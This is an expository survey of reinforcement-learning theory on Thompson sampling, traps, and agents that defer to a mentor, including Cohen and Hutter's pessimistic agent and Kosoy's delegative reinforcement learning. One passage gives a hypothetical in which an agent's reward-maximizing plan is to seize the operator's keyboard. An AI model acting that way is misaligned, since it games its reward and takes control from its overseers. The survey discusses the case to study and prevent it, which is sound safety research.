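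Random rewards complicate this, because a low reward may just be bad luck. The full proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its *own* behavior become accurate. The agent repeatedly draws any hypothesis $\rho$ that keeps a substantial probability, so following $\rho$'s optimal policy $\pi_\rho$ is part of its behavior. The same is true of $\pi_\mu$, the optimal policy for the true environment. Eventually $\rho$ and $\mu$ must nearly agree about what both policies would earn, so

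$$V^*_\mu \;\approx\; V^{\pi_\mu}_\rho \;\le\; V^*_\rho \;\approx\; V^{\pi_\rho}_\mu$$

The inequality holds because no policy does better than $\pi_\rho$ under $\rho$. It follows that $\pi_\rho$ earns almost as much in the true environment as the best possible policy. The proof does not establish how long this takes.

### Four senses of "optimal in the end"

A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ goes to zero in every environment on the list. Because the gap is random, "goes to zero" can mean several things.

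| Sense | Requirement | Did the 2016 paper prove it for Thompson sampling? |
|---|---|---|
| In mean | the gap at step $t$, averaged over possible runs, goes to zero | yes |
| In probability | the chance that the gap at step $t$ exceeds any fixed size goes to zero | yes (equivalent to the first) |
| Weak | in almost every run, the gap averaged over time goes to zero | left open |
| Strong | in almost every run, the gap itself goes to zero | no, it proved the opposite |

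In the counterexample to the strong sense of optimality, the agent can collect 0.5 at every step or spend two steps without reward on a detour to a door. As far as the agent knows, the door might open on some unknown date and give access to a reward of 1, but in fact it never opens. Each visit rules out all the opening dates so far and none of the later ones, so the agent keeps coming back to check. Halfway through the detour, someone who knew the truth would turn back, but the agent keeps acting on its sample and goes on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the optimum, however late in the run it is. Because the visits never stop, this gap keeps recurring and strong optimality fails, but the visits become rare enough for optimality in mean.

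No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but some randomized ones can. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent called Inq that achieves this under ordinary discounting. It explores more often when it expects to learn more. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that another agent, AIQI, is strongly optimal to within a margin $\varepsilon$.

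### The agent that stops exploring

In a bandit, the Bayes-optimal Gittins policy can permanently settle on the wrong arm. Laurent Orseau proved more generally that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. He called this the "good enough effect".

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either yields 0 forever, or yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first case, and a probability of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to the change happening at step $i$, counting from step 0.

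At first, exploring is worthwhile. Action 1 already pays at step 0 with probability 1/4, so trying it once and then keeping the better action is worth $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, while never trying it is worth 0.5. But suppose a try at step 100 fails. The chance that action 1 will ever pay is then only 1/103, and a further try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

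The agent therefore never tries again. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent gets half of what it could from then on.

A Thompson sampling agent would find out. Until it tries action 1 again, its chance of drawing a hypothesis under which action 1 already pays rises toward 1/103, or about 1% per draw, which is enough to ensure that it eventually tries.

### Recovering from mistakes

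Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it can still do. Regret compares it with the best policy from the first step, so regret also counts the opportunities that the agent has destroyed. To limit regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big| \to 0$$

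Both terms measure the best value still available at step $t$. In the first, the agent has acted optimally until then, while in the second it has followed some other policy $\pi$, however bad. Recoverability means that the difference between the two terms goes to zero as $t$ grows.

An agent that can always find its way back may still lose too much value on the way. Suppose bad behavior can leave a robot 100 steps from its workplace, and it receives no reward while returning. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 100 steps account for 63% of the remaining value, even if the robot gets lost after a million steps, so the environment fails the definition. This share shrinks over time only if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, as it does under the discount function $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. With that function, the robot loses about 39% of the remaining value if it gets lost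 at step 10,000, but only 5% at step 1,000,000.

In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $T$. Late in the run, the agent does almost as well as it can from its current position, and that position is almost as good as any it could have reached. The proof also requires discount weights that are positive and never increase, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than time. Without the limit on the horizon, a single period of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's running time.

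Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in mean. In a bandit where one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, suppose an agent picks the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in a million steps, so its regret is low. But at each of those steps the policy's value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimal value, so the policy isn't asymptotically optimal in mean.

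### Two mirror-image worlds

A trap is a state from which lost long-term value can never be recovered. The simplest example has two possible worlds and one choice that matters. In the first world, action *a* leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action *b* leads to 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In the second world, the rewards are swapped.

If the agent gives each world a probability of 1/2, Thompson sampling draws the wrong one half the time and falls into the trap. The agent then learns which world it is in, but too late to use the knowledge. No other algorithm does better on average, because an agent that picks *a* with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second, and these average $T/2$ for every $p$. Its expected regret is therefore at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds.

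Osband and Van Roy point out that the limit applies even if the agent knows everything about this problem except which action is which. Proofs for MDPs without resets therefore have to exclude such problems. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) list three ways to get a useful guarantee. A designer can assume that every mistake is repairable, give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disasters, or let it ask a mentor.

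Yet every policy is asymptotically optimal in the mirror worlds. $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ is the best value still available *after* the history $h_t$. In the trap, both this value and what the agent earns are zero, so the gap is zero. Plaut and colleagues object that this definition counts a trapped agent as a success. Leike and colleagues had already warned that asymptotic optimality should be taken "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

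No agent could do better than Thompson sampling in the mirror worlds, but a Bayes-optimal agent does better if we change the example slightly. Suppose *a* safely gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. Both agents assign a 99% probability to *b* being a trap and 1% to *b* leading to a reward of 1 forever. The Bayes-optimal agent always takes *a*, because *b*'s average reward is only 0.01. The Thompson sampling agent takes *b* whenever it draws the 1% hypothesis. It learns nothing about *b* from taking *a*, so the 1% stays the same until then. If *b* is a trap, the chance that the agent has fallen into it is 63% after 100 draws and 99% after 459.

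A Bayes-optimal agent can be too cautious when the danger is imaginary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows how to build a prior under which leaving a chosen policy almost certainly means zero reward forever. A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior sticks to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than some small amount, so it never finds out whether the threat is real. A Thompson sampling agent eventually tests the threat, even if it is real.

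Another option is to judge each action by its worst case. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent that does this. In simulation, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. Such an agent would also take *a* in the changed example. The rule doesn't help in the original mirror worlds, because both actions have the same worst case there.

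### Why an optimal agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents in general have this problem. Their argument is easiest to see with a robot that earns a reward of about 0.5 per step and can press a button at any time. Each press has a 1% chance of destroying the robot.

Suppose the robot has pressed the button seven times without harm and then stops for good. Everything it has seen also fits an imaginary world that matches the true one until the eighth press, which brings a reward of 1 forever. If the true world is computable, so is the imaginary one, and the robot is supposed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. But in the imaginary world, a robot that never presses again misses half of the available value at every step. An asymptotically optimal robot therefore can't stop for good after seven presses or any other number.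 The chance that it survives $n$ presses is $0.99^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem covers any event, including destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if a situation that a computer program could recognize keeps recurring, and some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If the robot were already earning almost 1 per step, it couldn't earn much more in any imaginary world, and it could safely stop exploring.

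Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem counts only opportunities that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal and cite the 2016 paper, but that paper left open whether it is. The argument still works for dangers like the button. If the robot had a positive chance of giving up the button for good, its average gap in the imaginary world would stay above a fixed amount, which optimality in mean rules out.

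They also ran a small experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, with the nearest rewards at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps, while an agent that left exploration to a mentor did better than all three. This is unsurprising because a Thompson sampling agent samples a complete map and acts as if it were correct, but a route through five unexplored cells is free of traps only about a third of the time.

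### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven assumption is mild, since few environments give almost the maximum reward forever. A designer could build one that does, but Cohen and colleagues say that letting the agent recognize this would basically freeze its policy. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Thompson sampling, would keep trying everything even without the assumption. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a related idea for a Bayes-optimal agent. The agent's actual rewards are close to the highest it considers possible, so it has little to gain from trying anything new.

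The more demanding condition is that the agent must do well in *every* computable environment. If the designer leaves out all the environments in which pressing the button is rewarded, Thompson sampling never presses it. But the designer has to know in advance that the button is dangerous, and the theorem of Leike and colleagues still applies only if the true environment is one of those that remain.

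The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an event can become inaccessible without the agent losing any ability to act. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it loses every opportunity to destroy itself, and argue that a person or an autopilot in that position has lost much of its ability to act. But suppose the first press of the button has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and each later press is half as dangerous as the one before. The robot could keep pressing forever with a 98% chance of survival. Its destruction would count as inaccessible, because no recurring opportunity carries a fixed risk, yet the robot would have lost none of its abilities.

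The theorem also does not establish when the disaster will happen. Priors over all computable environments usually favor simple ones, halving the probability for each extra bit that a description needs. If "the next press brings heaven" takes 50 more bits to describe than the agent's ordinary hypotheses, a Thompson sampling agent would need on the order of $10^{15}$ draws before it acted on that idea, and a real robot would wear out first. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast for any particular machine, but it does show that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal where a fatal mistake is possible.

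An agent that gives up this goal can still be unsafe. AIXI is a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. Ebtekar and Cohen note that it may stop exploring early, but its prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. If the prior doesn't identify the dangers, the agent has to learn about them from someone else, such as a mentor.

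## Can a posterior sample decide when to defer to a mentor?

An agent that chooses its actions by Thompson sampling never asks for help when asking reduces its reward, because asking is then never the best action under any single hypothesis. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that chooses its own actions by a cautious worst-case rule and samples from its posterior only to decide whether to let a mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while its chance of deferring falls to zero. If it is cautious enough, it also probably never takes the action that first causes a given disaster, even if nobody has told it what counts as a disaster.

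As in the general setting where Leike and colleagues studied Thompson sampling, the agent has a countable list of world-models that includes the true environment. Here it also has a list of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following, and this list includes the mentor's real policy. The agent updates its beliefs about the world at every step, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. Rewards and values are between 0 and 1.

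### The pessimistic policy

The agent ranks its world-models from most to least probable and goes down the list until their total probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal M_t^\beta$. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest value that any world-model in the set predicts. It then prefers the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The result is the pessimistic value:

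$$Y_t = \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal M_t^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$$

Suppose a doctor's assistant program can give every patient the usual treatment or a new drug, and has these beliefs:

| World-model | Posterior | Value of usual treatment | Value of new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works very well | 60% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The drug works fairly well | 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The drug soon leads to disaster | 8% | 0.4 | 0 |
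| All others | 2% | | |

With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent must include the first three world-models, which cover 98%. The new drug's pessimistic value is 0, so the agent gives the usual treatment and $Y$ is 0.4. An agent that maximized expected value would give the new drug, which is worth at least 0.72 on average. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.8$ would also give the new drug, because the first two world-models already cover 90%.

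Cohen and Hutter motivate their approach with an example in which an operator types an agent's rewards at a keyboard. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in the other it depends on which keys are pressed. Under the second, the best plan is to seize the keyboard. If both world-models are in the top set, that plan's pessimistic value is at most the value the first predicts for it, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and add that reassuring arguments need more rigor than worrying ones.

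A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it might never find out that a better policy is safe unless a mentor shows it.

### The query rule

At each step, the agent decides whether to defer as follows.

1. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model from their posteriors.
2. Calculate $X$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model from now on.
3. Draw a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
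4. Defer if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise follow the pessimistic policy.

In the example, $Y$ is 0.4. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the mentor can tell which patients can safely take the new drug. In 30% of draws, the sampled mentor has this skill and $X$ is 0.9. In the rest, $X$ is at most 0.4. The agent defers only if it draws a skilled mentor and $Z$ is below 0.5, which has probability $0.3 \times 0.25$, or 7.5%. If later evidence lowers the probability that the mentor has this skill to 1%, the agent defers 0.25% of the time.

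The mentor can win this comparison because $X$ refers to one sampled world, while $Y$ is a worst case over many. If the agent compared the mentor with its own best policy in the *same* sampled world, the mentor could never do better, and the agent would never ask. When $X$ is much larger than $Y$, the mentor could plausibly earn much more than the agent can safely count on.

If $Y$ is 0, every policy leads to zero reward under at least one of the top world-models. The agent then has no option it can consider safe, so it always defers.

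### Why the rule uses a sample and noise

The agent could instead compare $Y$ with the *average* of $X$ over its posterior. Suppose $X$ is 0.3 whenever the mentor lacks the skill. Then the average is above 0.4 only if the probability that the mentor is skilled is above 1/6. If a few unlucky observations lower that probability to 10%, the agent stops asking. It then no longer observes the mentor's behavior, so the probability may never rise back above 1/6, even if the mentor is in fact skilled.

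With the sampled rule, the agent still defers on 2.5% of steps at that point, just as Thompson sampling keeps testing a doubtful arm of a bandit.

The noise makes the agent defer less often when the mentor's advantage is smaller. Without the noise, the agent would defer in 30% of steps whether the skilled mentor's advantage was 0.5 or 0.001, but with it, an advantage of 0.001 leads to deferral in only 0.015% of steps. This lets deferral fade even though the agent may never be able to rule out some mentor-models that look very slightly better than its own policy. But $Z$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the agent never completely ignores a real advantage.

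$Z$ must also sometimes exceed 1, the largest possible difference between $X$ and $Y$. With $Z$ uniform between 0 and 2, the agent acts for itself at least half the time unless $Y$ is 0. The agent therefore keeps seeing the results of its own policy, and its predictions about that policy become accurate.

An earlier design by Cohen and others based the chance of asking the mentor on how much the agent expected to learn. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) calls it a "surprisingly intricate task" to make the requests taper off while the agent still learns to match the mentor.

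### Catching up with the mentor

Write $\pi^\beta$ for the pessimistic policy, $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy and $\mu$ for the true environment. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_t) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_t)\Big] \ge 0$$

In the long run, the pessimistic policy is therefore worth at least as much as the mentor's from wherever the agent is. This is a lower standard than asymptotic optimality, which would require the agent to try everything, whereas here the agent only has to learn what the mentor can show it. Like asymptotic optimality, this standard doesn't count value the agent has already lost in a trap, because the mentor could do no better from there.

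The proof begins with the top world-models. A world-model loses its posterior weight if its predictions keep differing from the truth. Cohen and Hutter proved that the weights of the remaining world-models add up to 1 in the limit, so eventually the top set contains only these. They all correctly predict what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it does now, but their predictions may still differ for policies that nobody is following.

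Suppose the mentor's policy kept outperforming the pessimistic policy by a fixed margin. The posterior probabilities of the true world and the true mentor never fall to zero, so the agent would keep drawing the true pair and deferring. By watching the mentor, it would learn what follows from one step of the mentor's behavior, then from two steps, and so on. If the mentor's advantage came from the first $k$ steps, the agent could raise its pessimistic value by copying the mentor for $k$ steps and then returning to its own policy. That is impossible, because the pessimistic policy already has the highest pessimistic value.

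The advantage must therefore come from rewards more than $k$ steps ahead, for every $k$. Discounting rules this out, because rewards beyond the effective horizon add almost nothing to the value.

Requests then fade because, for every pair of world-model and mentor-model that keeps some weight, the difference between $X$ and $Y$ ends up at or below zero. Since $Z$ is always positive, the chance that $X$ exceeds $Y + Z$ goes to zero. Both this proof and the one above also need $Y$ to be 0 only finitely often. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by assuming that the true rewards stay above some small positive number.

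Cohen also described the agent in a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). In a comment there, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the result as the agent querying its mentor finitely many times, but the theorem is weaker. If the chance of deferring at step $t$ were $1/t$, it would go to zero, but the agent would still defer infinitely many times.

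### Events that have never happened before

The safety theorem bounds the probability that an action by the agent causes the first occurrence of an event $E$, such as a patient receiving two particular drugs together.

The proof uses a hypothetical environment, $\mu_E$, that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions, so observations can't change the ratio of their probabilities. If $\mu_E$ starts out a thousandth as probable as $\mu$, it stays a thousandth as probable during that time.

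Suppose the twin is in the top set. Then any policy that would cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. If another policy has a positive value, the agent prefers it; otherwise, the agent defers. So the agent never causes $E$ itself.

The twin is certain to be in the top set if its posterior probability is above $1-\beta$, since the world-models that the agent leaves out have less than that in total. The only danger is that misleading evidence makes the probability of the truth, and with it that of the twin, fall too far. As in Liu and Li's analysis of wrong priors, the chance that the truth's probability *ever* falls to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. Setting $c = w(\mu_E)/(1-\beta)$, where $w$ is the prior probability, gives

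$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Unlike the results about the mentor, this one holds from the first step onward. It covers the agent's whole lifetime, not just each step separately.

The drawback is that $\beta$ must be extremely close to 1. Suppose the truth has a prior probability of one in a million and the prior halves for every extra bit of description. If describing $E$ takes 10 extra bits, the twin's prior is about one in a billion. To keep the risk below 1%, $\beta$ must then be within about $10^{-11}$ of 1. Each further bit needed to describe $E$ halves this margin.

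Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raises the probability of the truth to 50%, a $\beta$ of about 99.9995% is enough. But this doesn't help with the 10 bits, because the mentor's demonstrations never distinguish the truth from its twin.

The agent's list must also contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits. The designer doesn't have to define the disaster and only needs to know roughly how hard it would be to detect. In his forum post, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such a disaster.

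However, the theorem concerns actions that cause an event immediately, and a poison may take a week to kill. "The agent takes an action that will probably cause a death later" is also an event, but detecting it requires predicting the future, which can take much more computation. Cohen acknowledges in the post that such an event may fall outside the limits.

The same reasoning can also be used to check another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member sees. The safe estimate of an action's risk is the highest that any member gives, after allowing for how plausible each member's theory is. These risk bounds also require the true theory to have a positive prior.

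### Doing only what the mentor might do

If $E$ is "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take", the mentor can't cause $E$. So as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1, provided that a program can detect such actions within the limits. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It only excludes actions that the mentor has exactly zero chance of taking. A tired doctor might make almost any mistake once in a million prescriptions, so the corollary doesn't exclude those mistakes.

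A later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), applies the principle to agents that incur a penalty for departing from an imitation of a trusted policy. With an ordinary Bayesian imitator, the penalty only discourages actions that the imitator's data rule out for the trusted policy, and in a new situation the data rule out very little. With a pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when it is uncertain, the penalty also discourages actions that the trusted policy might never take, but the imitator may keep needing human help.

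### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether an agent with $\beta$ close to 1 would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and found a simple counterexample. At each step the agent can choose heads, which gives a reward of 1, or tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and earns 3/4 on average.

They proved that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by a fixed amount, whatever $\beta$ is. The agent has to match the mentor's value of 3/4 from every late position. With a discount factor of 0.9, if it alternated between tails and heads, its value just before each tails would be only 0.737, because the lower reward comes first. So whenever it chooses tails, it soon has to choose heads more often than tails.

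Anyone who keeps count will eventually notice. Suppose an observer starts with equal odds on a fair coin and on one slightly biased toward heads. If the mentor made every choice, the chance that the observer would ever become 99% sure of the bias would be about 1%. When the agent makes most of the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually, provided the biased coin's bias is small enough.

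This is consistent with the safety theorem, even though "the observer becomes 99% sure" is an unprecedented event that a simple program can detect. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent probably doesn't take the final step that causes the event. It chooses heads until the observer is almost 99% sure, and then one of the mentor's ordinary coin flips brings the observer to 99%. So an event that the mentor would almost never cause alone can become certain after the agent's earlier actions. The event is harmless here, but the same could happen with a dangerous one.

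The example also shows an advantage of this agent over one that simply imitates the mentor, which would go on choosing tails half the time. Outside such toy cases, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument that the agent would do better than its mentor. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that it is at least 99% sure are real, and they think people very often miss such patterns.

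### How long it takes

None of the results about the mentor gives a time by which it must hold. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance guarantees for agents in environments this general, except guarantees about predicting the results of the agents' own policies. One obstacle is that an agent with a prior over all computable environments can be very slow to gain confidence in statements about the distant future. Ebtekar and Cohen note that its confidence that no future reward will be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

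The query rule adds its own delay because the agent makes a new draw at every step. The problem is similar to that of an agent that redraws at every step and so almost never reaches the end of a long chain of states. Suppose the mentor needs ten steps in a row to demonstrate something useful, and the agent's own actions would undo any progress. If the agent defers 7.5% of the time, it will defer ten times in a row in about one of every 180 billion attempts. The proof only requires this probability to be above zero.

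Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids this by handing control to a mentor for long stretches at random times, without drawing from a posterior. They proved that it does at least nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. That is about 10,000 steps in a million, ignoring constants and a slight increase in the exponent. Their safety bound doesn't depend on the prior probability of the true environment either. Under stronger assumptions, such as a finite list of hypotheses, delegative reinforcement learning also has a finite bound.

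Computation is an even bigger obstacle. Cohen and Hutter give an explicit algorithm that approximates the agent, but it considers every possible history up to the planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a planning error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so two actions and two possible rewards give $4^{459}$ histories, or about $10^{276}$. A practical version would have to approximate both the planning and the posterior. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, gives a faster way to estimate uncertainty with Gaussian processes. The computing time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that amount.

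A team at AI Safety Camp, with Cohen as its research mentor, built a simpler agent that keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action. It judges each action by a low quantile of that distribution instead of taking a worst case over world-models. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a test on a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping off the edge meant zero reward forever. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, did better than a mentor who made random safe moves, and never fell off. This is encouraging, but a random mentor is easy to beat, and in a world this small the agent can see nearly every situation many times.

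### How much caution is too much

The safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If $\beta$ is high enough to stop the agent from causing a disaster that takes 30 bits to describe, it also stops the agent from being the first to try a harmless new treatment that takes 30 bits to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen report the same limitation for their agent, which can't achieve anything new and simple to describe unless its mentors could.

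A high $\beta$ also means the agent needs more observations before it acts for itself. In his post, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Shah similarly doubts that a method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. No experiment has settled this, since the formal agent takes too much computation to run on anything but the simplest problems.

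### What the mentor has to get right

The theorem gives no protection against the mentor's own actions. This matters most at the start, when a very pessimistic agent can rule out very little. Its pessimistic value will often be zero, so it will defer at nearly every step.

A mentor's mistake can also set a precedent. If the mentor once prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs and the patient survives, the continued rewards refute the imaginary twin. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent won't prescribe the combination. The designer could treat a *second* use as a separate event, but that event takes slightly longer to describe and so needs a slightly higher $\beta$.

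It is also not enough for the mentor to be safe when working alone. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who takes over inherits the results of whatever the agent and any other mentors did before. For example, a surgeon who never loses a patient in her own operations may still lose one when she takes over halfway through someone else's.

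## Can an agent act on samples and defer only when an action may be unsafe?

The pessimistic agent samples from its posterior to decide when to defer, and chooses its own actions by a worst-case rule. The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead samples to choose its actions. It draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that is optimal under it, as in PSRL, but before each action it checks whether the mentor might take that action. If it can't be sure, it defers. Kosoy proved limits on the agent's regret and on how often it defers. These limits hold even when the environment contains traps, and the regret counts everything lost since the first step.

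### The algorithm

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states, and the agent knows the reward in every state. The agent has a list of $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely at first. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The designer chooses an interval length $T$ and a small probability $\eta$.

1. Draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs and keep it for $T$ steps.
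2. At each step, find the action that is optimal under that hypothesis.
3. Take the action if the mentor has some chance of taking it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, defer.
4. Update the beliefs on the next state and, after deferring, on the mentor's choice. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is now below $\eta$.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, then at each remaining step it takes any action that passes the check, or defers if none does.

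Suppose an agent chooses a daily drug for a patient with a chronic illness. The usual drug gives a reward of 0.4 a day. Of two new drugs, one gives 0.9 a day and the other destroys the patient's liver, after which the reward is 0 forever. The agent has two hypotheses, which disagree about which new drug is the good one. Under both, the doctor knows which one is good, and gives it on 10% of days and the usual drug on the rest.

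A PSRL agent would destroy the liver on the first day with probability 1/2. Kosoy's agent also starts by picking one of the new drugs, but under the other hypothesis the doctor would never give that drug, so the agent defers. On most days the doctor gives the usual drug, so the agent learns nothing. After ten deferrals on average, the doctor gives one of the new drugs, and the agent rules out the hypothesis that this drug is the deadly one. From then on it gives the good drug every day without deferring. It earns 0.9 a day, twice what the doctor would average alone.

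In the two mirror-image worlds, a single deferral would show the agent which action is safe.

The agent is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on its list, because any action that passes the check is then one the real mentor might take. The theorem assumes the mentor never enters a trap.

### What the mentor has to do

Kosoy calls a mentor $\epsilon$-sane if, in every state, the mentor

- never takes an action that enters a trap, and
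- takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

To define a trap exactly, she uses the best long-run average reward available from a state $s$:

$$V^0(s) = \lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\max_\pi V^\pi(s)$$

An action enters a trap if it lowers the expected value of $V^0$. A delay of a million steps is harmless by this standard, because the value lost to it vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action is optimal if it is the best choice for every discount factor close enough to 1.

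The first condition rules out any avoidable risk of permanent loss, however small. If one operation is even slightly more likely to kill the patient than another, a sane surgeon never performs it. The second condition is much more lenient. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the mentor can choose badly almost 90% of the time, provided the harm is reversible. In a bandit, where there are no traps, a mentor who picks arms at random is sane. An agent that always deferred to such a mentor would lose a fixed share of the reward forever, so the agent has to learn to do better than the mentor.

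The agent also starts out certain that its mentor is sane, because every hypothesis on its list must describe a mentor who is sane in that hypothesis's environment.

### Why the agent can't defer often

To bound the number of deferrals, Kosoy uses the argument that Russo and Van Roy applied to regret. The agent starts with $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty about which of the $N$ hypotheses is true. If every deferral provides some minimum amount of information, the agent soon has nothing left to learn and stops deferring.

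When the agent defers instead of taking an action, the mentor has a chance above $\epsilon$ of taking that action under the drawn hypothesis, and no chance under at least one other. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least $\eta$, because the agent has discarded everything below that. The mentor's choice is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy proved that its expected information is at least

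$$\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\big)$$

which is close to $\eta\epsilon/e$ when $\epsilon$ is small. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of deferrals}] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\big)}$$

For the two new drugs, the limit is about 36, compared with the actual average of 10.

The agent can also defer after discarding the drawn hypothesis. It does so only if each action is impossible for the mentor under at least one remaining hypothesis, so whatever the mentor does eliminates at least one hypothesis.

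The argument works only if the agent discards unlikely hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the agent keep deferring, although it would expect to learn almost nothing each time. The agent might discard the true hypothesis, but the total risk of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, because each hypothesis it discards has a posterior probability below $\eta$, and it discards at most $N-1$ hypotheses before only one is left.

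The information argument requires the exact posterior, but discarding hypotheses makes the agent's beliefs differ from it. Kosoy handles this with an imaginary environment in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis as soon as its probability falls below $\eta$. If the signal doesn't come, none of the hypotheses below $\eta$ can be true, so discarding them follows Bayes' rule. The imaginary and real environments differ only if the agent discards the true hypothesis, so the limit above applies to the real agent except in that case.

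### The bound on regret

Kosoy multiplies regret by $1-\gamma$, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, it is at most

$$C\left(N\eta + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta}} + \Big(|\mathcal A|+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^2}\right)$$

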